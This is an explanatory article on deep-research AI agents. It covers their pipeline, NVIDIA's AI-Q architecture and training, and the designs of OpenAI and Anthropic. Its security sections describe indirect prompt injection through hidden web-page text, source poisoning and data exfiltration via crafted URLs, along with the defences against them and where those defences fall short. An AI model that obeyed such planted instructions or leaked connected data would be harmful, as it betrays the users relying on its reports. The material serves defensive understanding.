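# Deep-research agents: how they are built, ranked and attacked

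## What a deep-research agent is and whom it has to trust

A deep-research agent is a computer system that answers an open question by searching repeatedly, reading what it finds and writing a long report with citations. It runs on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which produces text in response to text. At launch, OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) put the wait for a report at 5 to 30 minutes. During that time the agent searches the open web and, if the user allows it, private material such as uploaded files, an email account or a company's document store. The link that lets it read a private source is called a connector.

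Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research Agents*, define these agents by their combination of "dynamic reasoning, adaptive planning, and iterative tool use", ending in a comprehensive output. Java, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Deep Research*, argue that the long report is incidental. They say a question calls for deep research when answering it takes many separate pieces of information, each about a paragraph long, and when finding, processing or combining those pieces takes real thought. In the conference slides for the same work, Java, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) put the typical minimum at 20 pieces and 10 queries. "List of papers accepted at NeurIPS 2024" does not qualify, because compiling it takes little reasoning. A list of all Oscar-winning films that run 80 to 95 minutes and are based on books by women does qualify, unless somebody has already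 published that list. The definition is slightly awkward because whether a question counts depends partly on what is already on the web.

The wide search and the long report both matter for security, because the search brings in text from many strangers and the report's length makes it hard for the reader to see who contributed what.

### How it differs from its neighbours

Three older kinds of system look similar. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches passages from a document store and gives them to a model before it answers, usually once per question; many company help-desk bots work this way. A chatbot with search runs a few web searches and replies in a paragraph or two. A web agent operates websites on the user's behalf: it books the flight or fills in the form. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Deep Research Agents*, a survey from Peking University, compare the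 four from a security point of view, and the table follows their comparison. (Their term for the chatbot with search is "agentic search".)

| | RAG | Chatbot with search | Web agent | Deep-research agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it reads | A curated or private collection | The open web, through a search service | The live sites it operates | The open web, forums and wikis, PDFs, private documents |
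| Rounds of retrieval | One per question | Several | As its actions require | Tens to hundreds |
| Who writes the queries | The user | The model | The model | The planning model and its helpers |
| What comes out | A short answer | A short answer with citations | Actions with side effects | A long report with citations |
| Main harm | A wrong answer | A wrong answer | An unsafe action | A misleading report that people take for research |

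The categories in these columns increasingly overlap. Some RAG systems now search repeatedly, and Luo and colleagues note that recent products combine research with actions such as sending emails. Even an agent that only reads has some effect on the outside world, since its queries and page requests reach other people's servers.

### Where the design came from

The basic pattern dates from *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-only browser with a few commands to search, follow links, find phrases, scroll and quote. At each step, the model's only record of earlier steps was a short written summary. When the model quoted a passage, the software stored it with the page's title and domain. After browsing ended, the model received the question and the stored passages and wrote an answer that cited them.

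*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) made the reasoning between searches explicit. It prompts a model to alternate between writing a thought, taking an action such as a Wikipedia lookup, and reading an observation, the text the lookup returns. In a thought, the model might write that a paragraph lacks the date it needs and propose another page to try. All of this stays in the model's context, the text it works from, so each new action can depend on every earlier observation.

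Commercial products followed once models could keep this up for longer. Google launched first, in December 2024. *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini* (Citron, 2024) describes an agent that proposes a plan for the user to revise or approve, then searches, and then starts "a new search based on what it's learned". OpenAI, Perplexity and xAI launched their own versions in February 2025.

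### Four stages, followed through one request

Surveys divide the process in different ways. Luo and colleagues use four stages: planning, retrieval, evidence integration and report writing. They separate retrieval from integration because fetching bad content and treating it as true are different failures.

Suppose an analyst at an electric bicycle maker asks an agent to compare battery pack suppliers A, B and C for a new cargo model. She connects it to a folder of internal memos and lets it search the web. One memo records that A, the current supplier, delivered late twice in the spring. Another gives the number of packs the company needs (40,000) and the launch month (March), neither of which is public.

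The agent starts by planning. Some products first clarify the request. In ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's guide for developers, an intermediate model asks the user clarifying questions and then rewrites the request in more detail. The agent breaks the comparison into price, delivery, safety and financial health, and writes search queries, called sub-queries, for each part. It sends "Supplier B battery pack recall" and "Supplier C production capacity" to a web search engine, and "Supplier A late deliveries" to the memo folder. In larger systems, one model call, the orchestrator, divides the work and assembles the result. It might give each supplier to a subagent, a separate model run with its own context that does one part of the research and returns a summary.

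In the retrieval stage, the search engine returns a ranked list for each sub-query, and the agent opens some of the results. For supplier B, it reads the company's product page, a safety certificate, an article in a trade magazine and a forum thread where riders complain about batteries. It also reads the two memos. All this text goes into the same context as the analyst's request.

The magazine article mentions that B moved production to a new plant over the summer, but the certificate names the old plant. Nothing the agent has read so far shows whether the new plant is certified, so it writes a sub-query that was not in any plan and that the analyst might never have thought of, "Supplier B new plant battery certification", and finds the plant in the certifier's public register. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called LLatrieval that does this routinely.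 It checks whether the documents it has support an answer, has the model identify what knowledge is missing, writes a new query for it, and repeats until the evidence is sufficient.

In evidence integration, the agent sorts what it has found. Two news stories about C copy one press release, so they should count as a single source. B's website gives a delivery time of six weeks, but a forum user reports fourteen, so the agent has to decide which figure to use in the report. Luo and colleagues observe that most systems leave such decisions to the model's implicit judgment of a source's authority, consistency and timeliness.

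Finally, the agent drafts a section for each part of the comparison and attaches citations to the claims. A check of the draft shows that the price table has no entry for C, so the agent searches again. It finds nothing, and the second draft states that C publishes no prices. The finished report is a dozen pages long, has forty citations and recommends B.

The return from reading to searching, as with B's new plant, is what makes these systems useful, and it is also their peculiar weakness. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research*, a different survey with the same short title, write the step as a function. In slightly simplified notation:

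*Q* = *M*(*P*, *s*, *E*)

Here *Q* is the next set of queries, *M* the model that generates them, *P* the overall plan, *s* the current sub-goal, and *E* the evidence gathered so far. The plan and sub-goal start from the user's request, but the evidence comes from whoever wrote the pages. A bad passage can therefore change what the agent searches for next, and so which pages it reads, as well as its answer. In single-round RAG, the only query is the user's question, which doesn't depend on *E*, so a bad passage can spoil only the answer to that question.

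A designer could cut this link by having the model write all its sub-queries at the start. Shi and colleagues call this parallel planning and say it is fast but cannot use intermediate evidence or correct earlier decisions. An agent built that way would have missed the question about B's new plant. Luo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about defences that fix a program's course before it reads anything untrusted. These defences can protect actions such as sending a report, but not the direction of the research, which has to depend on the evidence the agent finds.

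### Five trust boundaries

A trust boundary is a point where a system takes something from, or gives something to, a party it does not control. Luo and colleagues identify five such boundaries on the path from request to report.

The **user** may have bad intentions. Someone with access to the bicycle company's account could ask for "background" on B's sales director to get a home address, a daily routine and the names of relatives. Each fact might already be public, but a stalker would want them all together, and OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) warns that an agent makes them easier to assemble.

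**Search engines and web pages.** The survey describes this as the widest boundary and the most studied. Any publisher can write a page, and third parties decide how search engines rank it. Supplier C could fill its site with text designed for generative engine optimization (GEO), which means writing web content so that AI systems are more likely to retrieve, cite or recommend it. Much of this is ordinary marketing, but there is no sharp line between that and manipulation. C could instead post a glowing comment in the riders' forum. Forum threads and Wikipedia articles are user-generated content (UGC), pages that members of the public can write or edit. A popular thread already has the search ranking that a new page would have to earn.

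The agent reaches the web through a search service, which may have advertising positions or a relay run by another company. Whoever controls any of these can insert an entry into the results, and the agent may treat it like any other. They can also see the agent's queries. If the agent searches for "40,000 cargo bicycle battery packs March delivery", the search provider can infer the launch plan from the query alone.

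**The feedback from evidence to plan** is the loop described above, and it counts as a boundary even though it lies inside the agent. Suppose a fake news item reports a fire at B's new plant. The agent reads it early and spends its next ten searches on fires, insurance claims and battery accidents, so a comparison that was supposed to cover price and delivery ends up with a long section on fire risk. Later pages can do damage without matching anything the analyst asked, as long as one of the agent's own sub-queries finds them. When an orchestrator delegates to subagents, their summaries cross this boundary too.

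**The reader of the report.** The head of purchasing reads the recommendation, sees forty citations and signs the contract. One claim rests on the planted forum comment, but nobody is likely to open that link, and anyone who did would find that the page supports the claim. Nakano and colleagues worried in 2021 that citations make an answer look more authoritative and so may lead people to rely on it too heavily. The reader can also be another program, which may check even less.

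A connected email account does not fit this scheme well. It is a private source, and the user may think of it as safely inside the company, but any stranger who knows the address can put text into it.

### Injection, poisoning and exfiltration

Three terms recur in discussions of how these boundaries fail. People often use them loosely, partly because a single attack can involve all three.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that the agent will read, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. In direct prompt injection, the person typing to the model supplies the instructions. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" and attributes the problem to retrieval, which "blurs the line between *data* and *instructions*". A web page and a user's request both reach the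 model as text, and nothing in that text reliably marks which of them the model should obey. In the supplier example, C's product page might contain a passage, invisible to human visitors, that tells AI systems to rank C first. OpenAI compares the technique to phishing, with the model in place of the person who falls for the email.

Poisoning means placing misleading content where the agent will retrieve it, with or without instructions in it. Poisoning without instructions is harder to deal with. Suppose C claims on its page that it delivers in four weeks, and repeats the claim on two other sites it controls. A filter that looks for commands in web pages finds none, and the agent draws wrong conclusions while doing what the analyst asked. Luo and colleagues note that the content need not even be false, since true but irrelevant material can also mislead an agent. They argue that this part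 of the problem concerns the credibility of information, and that defences against prompt injection do not address it.

Exfiltration means sending private data to someone who should not have it, and it can happen in several ways. In a common one, described in OpenAI's guidance on links, an attacker induces a model to request a web address that has private data written into it, then reads the data in the log of the server that received the request. The user may notice nothing, because loading an image in the background is enough to send the request. Connectors increase the risk. Embrace The Red's security blog post *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data* points out that all the sources connected to an agent share one trust boundary, so data from one can end up in another. For example, a memo from the company folder could be sent in a query to an outside service.

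Injection, poisoning and exfiltration differ in what they damage and how they can be stopped. Injection takes control of the agent's behaviour away from the user, and the natural defence is to keep the model from following instructions it finds in its sources. Poisoning can corrupt the report even when the agent obeys the user, so the defence has to assess whether sources are reliable. Exfiltration leaks private information even when the report is entirely true, and the defence is to limit what the agent can send out. OpenAI's system card lists both wrong answers and exfiltration as possible results of prompt injection, and the company dealt with them separately. It trained the model to resist planted instructions and barred the agent from constructing its own web addresses, so that a successful injection would still have trouble getting data out. Neither measure would help with C's false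 delivery times, or with an agent that types the March launch into a search box without being attacked.

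## NVIDIA AI-Q: how a leaderboard winner is built

AI-Q is an open-source deep-research agent from the chip maker NVIDIA. NVIDIA calls it a blueprint, a working example that companies can run on their own machines and adapt. By March 2026 it led two leaderboards. *How NVIDIA AI-Q Reached #1 on DeepResearch Bench I and II* (Biswas, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 55.95 on DeepResearch Bench, which rates a report against a reference report, and 54.50 on DeepResearch Bench II, which checks a report against 70 or more yes-or-no requirements.

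NVIDIA publishes AI-Q's code and documentation, so outsiders can see how it works in more detail than they can with most commercial products. They can also see that the winning build was more elaborate than the one NVIDIA ships by default.

### One request, from question to report

Suppose the analyst from the bicycle maker asks AI-Q her question about battery suppliers A, B and C. The question first goes to an intent classifier, which NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes as a single model call that separates conversation from research and decides whether a research question needs shallow or deep treatment. A question about what AI-Q can do would get an immediate reply. A question about who makes the battery in a particular bicycle would go to the shallow researcher, a single agent limited by default to ten model turns and five rounds of tool calls. NVIDIA's *FAQ* says shallow research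 takes 30 to 60 seconds and deep research takes 2 to 10 minutes.

AI-Q can move a question from the shallow path to the deep one if the first answer falls short. It uses a crude test, checking whether the answer is empty or contains a phrase such as "unable to find" in its last 800 characters, so it does not escalate a wrong answer that sounds confident.

The supplier comparison needs the deep path. Before the research starts, a component called the clarifier may ask the analyst for missing context, such as whether price matters more to her than delivery. NVIDIA's *Configuration Reference* lists a default limit of three such exchanges.

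The next step is planning, which has two phases in the leaderboard build. A subagent called the scout first runs broad searches to see what material exists. It might find that the trade press has covered B's new plant and that C publishes no prices. A second subagent, the architect, then writes an outline, a list of search queries and a set of quality constraints, such as a rule that every price must carry a date. The architect also runs searches to test whether the outline makes sense. Biswas and colleagues argue that a plan made this way rests on what the agent found rather than on assumptions. Web pages also start to influence the report earlier than in a system that plans before it searches, because whatever ranks well in the scout's searches can affect which sections the report has.

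The orchestrator takes the plan and sends research tasks to the researcher, usually several in the course of a run. For each task the researcher starts five specialists in parallel. They share the same search tools and differ in what they look for:

- The evidence gatherer collects facts and figures from authoritative sources, such as B's safety certificate.
- The mechanism explorer looks for causes and theory, such as why some pack designs overheat.
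- The comparator wants head-to-head data and trade-offs.
- The critic searches for limitations and failures, which is where the riders' complaints would come in.
- The horizon scanner follows recent developments, such as B's move to the new plant.

Biswas and colleagues say that specialists of this kind often find evidence that a single generalist would miss. This is plausible, since a search for complaints returns different pages from a search for specifications, but they publish no comparison with a single generalist given the same number of searches.

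The researcher merges the five sets of findings into one brief with citations. A separate model call, starting with an empty context, then compares the brief with what the specialists wrote and restores relevant material that was lost in the merge. After receiving the briefs, the orchestrator checks them against the architect's quality constraints, orders more research where it finds gaps, and writes the report. An optional refiner then edits it.

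### Why the orchestrator never sees a web page

AI-Q's subagents return only a synthesis to the orchestrator, which never receives the raw search results. Biswas and colleagues present this as a way of handling long contexts. Search results are long and full of irrelevant text, and a model reasons less well with all of them in its context. NVIDIA's AI-Q tutorial refers to the "lost in the middle" problem, in which a model overlooks instructions buried deep in a long context. The tutorial's version of the system also limits what subagents receive. Its researcher gets the finished plan, a structured list of sections and queries, without the reasoning that produced it.

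The drawback is that a specialist has to decide which details to pass on before it is clear which ones will matter. For example, B's safety certificate names the old plant. The evidence gatherer might report that B holds a valid certificate and leave out the address, which looks trivial. Meanwhile, the horizon scanner reports that B has moved production. The orchestrator now has two true statements and no sign that they conflict, so it has no reason to check whether the new plant is certified. A single agent with both pages in its context could have noticed that the certificate was for the old plant.

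AI-Q has two steps for recovering lost evidence. The check on the researcher's brief uses the specialists' outputs, and the refiner uses the researcher's briefs. Neither step goes back to the pages, so both will miss the address if it isn't in any specialist's output.

Summaries also hide how independent the evidence is. If two specialists each cite a different one of the news stories about C that are based on the same press release, the stories look like independent sources that agree. The orchestrator receives their web addresses but not the wording that would reveal the copying.

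Separating the orchestrator from the specialists gives some protection against prompt injection. An instruction planted in a web page reaches the specialist that opens the page, but it can reach the orchestrator only if some of it survives in the specialist's output. The separation may make poisoned facts more dangerous, however, because a summary can strip out the boastful tone or anonymous forum handle that would have made a reader suspicious.

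### Training the researcher

In the leaderboard build, the researcher processed four times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as the planner and the orchestrator combined. NVIDIA trained a model for this role, starting from its own Nemotron 3 Super, which has 120 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and uses about 12 billion of them for each token.

The training began with research questions from three public datasets: about 17,000 from OpenScholar, 21,000 from ResearchQA and 2,457 from Fathom-DeepResearch-SFT. NVIDIA ran its whole workflow on them using GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and live web and paper search. This produced about 80,000 trajectories, or roughly two per question, each a full record of a run's plans, searches, results and text. NVIDIA then used a 32-billion-parameter judge model, Qwen3-Nemotron-32B-GenRM-Principle,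 to score the completed runs on qualities such as comprehensiveness, readability, accuracy and relevance, and kept about 67,000 of them.

(Biswas and colleagues also write that most of the trajectories ran out of time or exceeded the limit on tool calls. That is hard to square with keeping 67,000 out of 80,000, unless they mean most of those they discarded.)

The last step was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce examples. Nemotron's training made one pass through the trajectories in 5,615 steps and took about 25 hours on 128 NVIDIA H100 processors. That is about 3,200 processor-hours, a small fraction of what it takes to train a model of this size from scratch.

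So Nemotron learned to imitate another company's model of about the same size, working inside the same system. It probably learned mostly working habits, such as when to search again and how to write up findings with citations. Biswas and colleagues describe no step in which the judge compares a report with the pages it cites, so a well-written report based on a bad page could pass the filter and become a training example. They call the fine-tuned model "a major factor in the results", but they do not report how the same system scores with Nemotron before fine-tuning.

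### Keeping a long run from failing

Each agent and subagent in AI-Q often takes 32 or more steps, so small failure rates add up. If every step had a 1% chance of ending the run, more than a quarter of 32-step runs would fail. NVIDIA deals with this in middleware, ordinary software that sits between the model and its tools and corrects what passes through. Biswas and colleagues describe four corrections, based on failures they saw in records of earlier runs.

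Models sometimes call a tool by a name that does not exist, for example "search_web" where the system has "web_search_tool". The middleware cleans up the name, looks for it in a list of known aliases and, if it finds none, picks the closest match.

A reasoning model may also write out its thoughts and then stop without calling a tool or giving an answer. The surrounding program would treat the job as finished and end the run silently, with no result. The middleware detects this, keeps the reasoning in the context and prompts the model to continue.

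Budgets address the opposite failure, an agent that keeps searching and never writes anything. Each agent has a cap on tool calls. When it reaches the cap, the middleware first prompts the model to write up what it has. If the model still tries to search, the middleware takes its tools away so it can only produce text.

Finally, a model may return an incomplete report. The middleware checks for a minimum length and the expected sections, and sends an incomplete draft back with a request to continue.

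These four corrections are sensible fixes for common problems, but they address only the form of the work and don't involve checking what the web pages contain. An agent stops when it reaches its budget, whether or not it has enough evidence, and a report can have the right length and all its sections and still recommend the wrong supplier.

### Better research or a better score?

The leaderboard build has two more optional layers, the ensemble and the refiner, which NVIDIA recommends for "maximum report quality".

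The ensemble runs several complete research pipelines on the same question in parallel. A model then reads all the reports, picks one as the base and adds whatever is unique to the others. A proofreading pass removes traces of the process so the result reads like the work of one author.

Of the two, the ensemble more plausibly improves the research, because separate runs follow different links and one may find the certifier's register that the rest overlooked. AI-Q's merger combines the reports rather than keeping the claims that most runs support, as a voting ensemble would. It favours claims that only one run made, because those are the unique content, and Biswas and colleagues describe no check on whether the runs agree. If one run out of five finds C's false delivery time, that is enough to put it in the final report, and the proofreading makes it harder to see that the other four runs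 never found it. A scoring system that counts how many required facts a report contains will reward the added material, but it will detect added errors only if its requirements happen to cover them.

The refiner works on a finished report. Its instructions are to put numbers on vague claims, add detail about the companies and other entities involved, cut scaffolding, ground the risks, build comparison tables and strengthen causal reasoning. A reader would welcome most of these changes, but some are risky. Suppose the draft says that B's deliveries can be slow, and the refiner finds a figure in the researcher's brief and changes the sentence to say that B takes fourteen weeks. The new sentence looks better researched, but if the figure came from one rider in a forum, the vague version reflected the evidence more fairly.

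How NVIDIA derived these instructions matters for the score. Biswas and colleagues say they derived the prompt by "self-supervised meta-learning" against reference reports, which their own pipeline produced using only frontier models, the most capable ones available. They did not use the benchmark's reference reports, but the method still aims to make a report resemble one by a stronger model. Some of the resemblance will lie in the quality of the analysis and some in features such as tables and confident figures, and a judge model that compares reports may reward both.

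An ablation would test this by removing one component at a time and measuring again. Biswas and colleagues list the ensemble and the refiner among four ingredients that were "central to the result", but they publish no scores with either removed and do not say how many pipelines the ensemble ran. DeepResearch Bench also measures citations separately, but the team does not report that score. Without these results, it is reasonable to credit the two layers with part of the score, but it is unclear how much they improve the research.

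### What a user installs

The default version of AI-Q that accompanied the leaderboard result, version 2.0, was much simpler than the winning build. NVIDIA's *Deep Researcher Agent* describes one planner that writes four to six queries and one researcher that the orchestrator calls in two rounds. The default researcher ran on Nemotron 3 Nano, a model a quarter the size of Super, because, NVIDIA says, its hosted service for Super was overloaded. In the README, NVIDIA tells anyone who wants to match the leaderboard results to use two separate branches of the code, one for each benchmark. Biswas and colleagues speak of a "single stack", which fits the shared components, but a user has to choose between two variants of it.

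NVIDIA has since redesigned the system again. According to NVIDIA's *Change Log*, version 2.2 has a source router that recommends where to look, a planner, several researchers working at once, and a separate writer. NVIDIA's *aiq-frontend* page, the catalogue entry for the system's web interface, lists 2.2.1 as the latest version, updated on August 22, 2026. NVIDIA has also begun to call the product the NVIDIA Deep Researcher Agent.

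| | Leaderboard build | Version 2.0 default | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Scout, then architect | One planner, 4–6 queries | Optional source router, then one planner |
| Research | Five specialists in parallel, plus gap-filling | One researcher, two rounds | Up to six queries at once, each with its own worker |
| Who writes the report | Orchestrator | Orchestrator | Separate writer |
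| Ensemble and refiner | Optional | Not in the standard workflow | Not in the standard workflow |
| Model for research | Fine-tuned Nemotron 3 Super | Nemotron 3 Nano | Depends on the configuration |
| Model for orchestration and planning | Not named | GPT-OSS-120B | Depends on the configuration |

In version 2.0, the clarifier showed the user a research plan to approve before the deep research began. Version 2.2 removed the approval step, and the clarifier only asks for missing context, so the user loses a chance to correct the direction of the research early.

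The standard versions do include a citation check that does not rely on a model, which the leaderboard article leaves out. While the agent works, the software records the address of every source that its search tools return. It then deletes any citation in the finished report that it cannot match to this record. It also removes shortened links, truncated addresses and links to bare numerical addresses, and logs the reasons.

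This stops a model from inventing a source, which is a common failure. A link also passes if it points to a page beneath one that the agent retrieved, so an occasional citation may lead to a page the agent never read. More importantly, the check tests only whether the agent retrieved a source, not whether the source supports the sentence. The planted forum comment about supplier C would pass, since the agent did retrieve it.

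### Connecting private documents

The analyst also wants AI-Q to read the company's memos. NVIDIA's *Knowledge Layer* describes how the system handles document collections. The software splits each file into passages and converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When an agent sends a query, the store returns the best-matching passages, five by default. This is ordinary RAG, which the agent may use many times for one report.

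Operators can choose among four document stores. LlamaIndex runs on the same machine as AI-Q and suits development. NVIDIA's own RAG server handles many users, and companies that already use Azure AI Search or OpenSearch can connect those. AI-Q puts files that a user uploads through the web interface into a collection for that browser session and deletes the collection after 24 hours without activity.

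AI-Q can also write a one-sentence summary of each document and insert it into the agents' system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before anything else. The summaries show the agents which files exist, but they also place text derived from each document next to the agents' instructions, which is a concern when a document comes from outside the company.

AI-Q connects to other private systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which programs offer tools and data to language models. An MCP server might give access to financial records or a shared drive. AI-Q can log in with its own service account, in which case everyone who can use that source sees whatever the account can see. NVIDIA's *MCP Tools and Authentication* recommends this only where such shared access is acceptable. Alternatively, each user can authorise the connection, so that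 the agent can read only what that user may read. If a user's authorisation is missing, AI-Q refuses the job rather than silently leaving the source out of the report.

Users can choose which sources a request may draw on, and NVIDIA's FAQ calls this choice a hard boundary. The boundary applies only to tools that the operator has registered to a source; other tools stay active whatever the user selects. The source router only makes recommendations, so every worker gets all the tools that the user's selection leaves available. If the analyst selects both the web and the memos, the worker that reads a stranger's web page can also search the memos, which is the shared trust boundary that Embrace The Red's post warned about.

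NVIDIA says in a May 2026 post, *Add a Specialized Deep Research Skill to Agent Harnesses*, that AI-Q can do its research without raw documents leaving the customer's environment. The claim holds if the customer runs the models on its own hardware and restricts the agent to internal sources. In the default setup of version 2.0, however, the models ran on NVIDIA's servers, so passages from private documents went there for processing. Wherever the models run, web searches go to an outside provider, and the queries may reveal private information.

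### What NVIDIA says about security

According to the README for version 2.0, NVIDIA offers AI-Q "as is", and whoever deploys it is responsible for security in production. The deployer should have experts review the threats, define the trust boundaries, monitor the system, control access and keep the software up to date. This is normal for open-source software, but it means that a leaderboard position doesn't show how safely a given installation runs.

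Access control, for example, is off by default. According to NVIDIA's *Authentication*, this is for the convenience of developers working on their own machines. Turning it on takes more than one setting, because the server requires credentials only for requests to addresses that the operator has listed as external and treats all other requests as internal. If the operator enables authentication but forgets the list, the server lets everyone in without credentials. The README lists cost, exhausted resources and denial of service as consequences of missing access control. If private collections are attached, their documents could also be exposed.

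Logs can also contain private material. The README warns that they may include prompts and model outputs, and NVIDIA's *Production Considerations* adds that the server's logs show tool calls, which for a research agent include its searches. Version 2.2 introduced encryption, but it is off by default and covers only final outputs and the contents of some generated files. It does not cover the checkpoints, where AI-Q saves the state of an unfinished job.

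NVIDIA's advice on running code has changed as AI-Q has developed. Version 2.0 did not generate code that needed a sandbox, an isolated environment where a program can do little damage. Version 2.1 added skills that run code, such as data analysis, and a sandbox from the cloud company Modal that starts fresh for each job. Version 2.2 added NVIDIA's own OpenShell as an experimental option. NVIDIA describes both sandboxes on its current product page as isolated and "job-scoped". But according to the configuration guide, all jobs in the OpenShell setup that ships with AI-Q share one sandbox, with a separate folder for each, and NVIDIA recommends this setup only for a single trusted operator.

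In the README, NVIDIA also encouraged deployers to add NeMo Guardrails, its software for checking text against a set of rules, and promised built-in support later. It has since added that support. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrails*, the checks can run around the whole workflow, the shallow researcher and the deep researcher, and each can pass a text, change it or block it. To switch on a guardrail, the operator has to define it in the configuration file and attach it to the component it should protect. In NVIDIA's example configuration, the checks on the workflow and the deep researcher are active, but those on the shallow researcher are not. Only one of the eleven configurations that ship with AI-Q is set up for guardrails.

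The gap at the shallow researcher is less serious than it sounds, because its answers still go through the check on the whole workflow. A larger limitation is that, even with every guardrail attached, none of them examines the web pages that arrive while the researcher is working. The guardrails check only what goes into a component at the start and what comes out at the end, such as the analyst's question and the finished report. A guardrail on the final report may still catch a leaked password or an abusive passage, but it has nothing to check supplier C's false delivery time against.

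## Research agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

The best-known deep-research agents come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All three companies keep their code closed, so most of what outsiders know comes from announcements, help pages and a few engineering articles. OpenAI has described a single model that it trained to search and read in one long run. Anthropic has described a lead agent, the equivalent of AI-Q's orchestrator, which gives parts of the question to subagents working in parallel. Google has published more about its agent's cost and user controls than about how the agent divides the work.

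### One model trained to search

OpenAI launched deep research on February 2, 2025, using a version of its o3 model. OpenAI trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour in the better ones more likely. NVIDIA's researcher model learned by copying recorded runs, whereas a model trained by reinforcement learning can find search habits that nobody has demonstrated to it. According to OpenAI's system card, the deep research model learned to search, click, scroll, interpret files, and run Python code for calculations and graphs. It also learned to backtrack and change course in response to what it found, according to the launch announcement.

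OpenAI has not published its training procedure in enough detail for anyone to repeat it. Search-R1, an open system by Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), shows how this kind of training works on a small scale. The model receives a factual question and reasons in writing. It can search for information by writing a query between two markers. The software then pauses the model, looks up the query in a copy of Wikipedia and adds the best-matching passages to the context. The model can search again or give a final answer. A run receives a reward of 1 if its answer matches the reference answer, and 0 otherwise.

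The reward ignores how the model searched, so training has to infer what helped by comparing runs. In one of the two algorithms that Jin and colleagues tried, the model attempts the same question several times, and each run gets a score relative to the others:

*A* = (*r* − *m*) / *s*

Here *r* is the run's reward, *m* the average reward of all the runs on that question, and *s* the standard deviation of those rewards. Training makes what the model wrote in a run more likely if *A* is positive and less likely if *A* is negative. Suppose the model tries a question eight times and gets it right twice. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct run scores about +1.7 and each wrong run about −0.6. If all eight runs succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. The questions therefore have to be ones the model sometimes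 gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

Jin and colleagues leave the retrieved passages out of this adjustment because training would otherwise also push the model to reproduce Wikipedia sentences that the model did not write.

Over many questions, the model learns when it needs to search, how to word a query, whether the results are good enough and when to stop. Every step in a run gets the same credit, so a model that searches badly and then guesses right gets credit for the bad searches too. Averaging this out takes many more runs.

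### Why rewards need checkable answers

A program can check the answer to "Which plant makes Supplier B's battery packs?" by comparing it with a short reference answer. "Which supplier should we choose?" has no such reference, so a grader has to judge a whole report to decide the reward. Training will then favour whatever the grader scores highly, which may include length, confident wording and many citations, whether or not they make the report more accurate.

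According to its system card, OpenAI used both tasks with known answers and more open-ended tasks with rubrics, which are lists of specific requirements for a good response. A reasoning model graded both kinds. A rubric makes it harder to score well on style alone, but it covers only the requirements its writers thought of.

Even a perfect answer check leaves a gap that matters for security. A model learns to distrust bad pages only if it meets them in training and they lead it to wrong answers. A fixed copy of Wikipedia contains few pages that somebody wrote to mislead a research agent. OpenAI trained its model to browse more widely, but OpenAI still warned at launch that it might fail to tell authoritative information from rumours and often conveyed uncertainty badly. (Search training can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, which a later section covers.)

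In an interview with Sequoia Capital, Isa Fulford and Josh Tobin, who led the product at OpenAI, argued for training the whole process on its final result. They said the alternative was to "glue together models" that nobody had optimised for the complete task, and they expected much worse results from it. Their colleague Zhiqing Sun, quoted by IT Brief New Zealand, said the model interleaves its reasoning with searches and data processing. A single run can also keep conflicting pages in one context, where the model may notice the conflict. But searches made one after another take a long time, and their results accumulate in a context of limited size.

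### A lead agent with subagents

Anthropic addresses both problems by running several searches at once in separate contexts. *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025, describes the design of Research, a feature of the Claude assistant. The lead agent first thinks about the question and saves a plan to a separate memory, because the system cuts off its context beyond 200,000 tokens and the plan could be lost. It then creates subagents, usually three to five at a time. Each one searches, considers the results, refines its next query and returns its findings. The lead agent can create more subagents if it sees gaps. Once the lead agent has enough information, a citation agent goes through the report and the documents to find the passage that supports each claim.

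In the article's best-known result, a lead agent running on Claude Opus 4, with subagents running on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, outperformed Opus 4 working alone by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test. In one example, the agents had to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

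The 90.2% is a relative gain, and Anthropic does not give the underlying scores. If the maximum score is 100, the single agent scored at most about 53, because a 90.2% gain on anything higher would exceed the maximum. So the test was hard for a single agent, and Anthropic says the advantage was greatest on questions with many independent parts. The result is good evidence that subagents help with such questions, but weak evidence about research in general.

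The comparison also mixes the effect of the multi-agent design with the effect of using more tokens. Anthropic reports that agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a multi-agent system used nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Anthropic's engineers conclude that multi-agent systems work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem. A fairer test of the design would give a single agent the same number of tokens, perhaps over several runs, but Anthropic reports no such test.

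OpenAI saw something similar with its single model. A chart in its launch announcement shows the pass rate on expert-level tasks rising with the number of tool calls allowed. Both designs get better answers by searching more, but OpenAI's does this in one longer run, while Anthropic's uses several parallel runs, which is faster. Anthropic says that running subagents and tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% for complex questions.

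These figures come from Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which are long out of date. Newer models would likely change them, since the article reports that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved results more than doubling the older model's token budget did. A stronger single agent might close part of the gap, or stronger subagents might widen it. Anthropic does not appear to have published a newer comparison. Google has published more recent figures for what a research task consumes.

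### Where parallel work goes wrong

Anthropic's engineers report that agents in early versions of their system created 50 subagents for simple questions, searched endlessly for sources that did not exist, and distracted one another with updates. Some agents kept working when they already had enough results.

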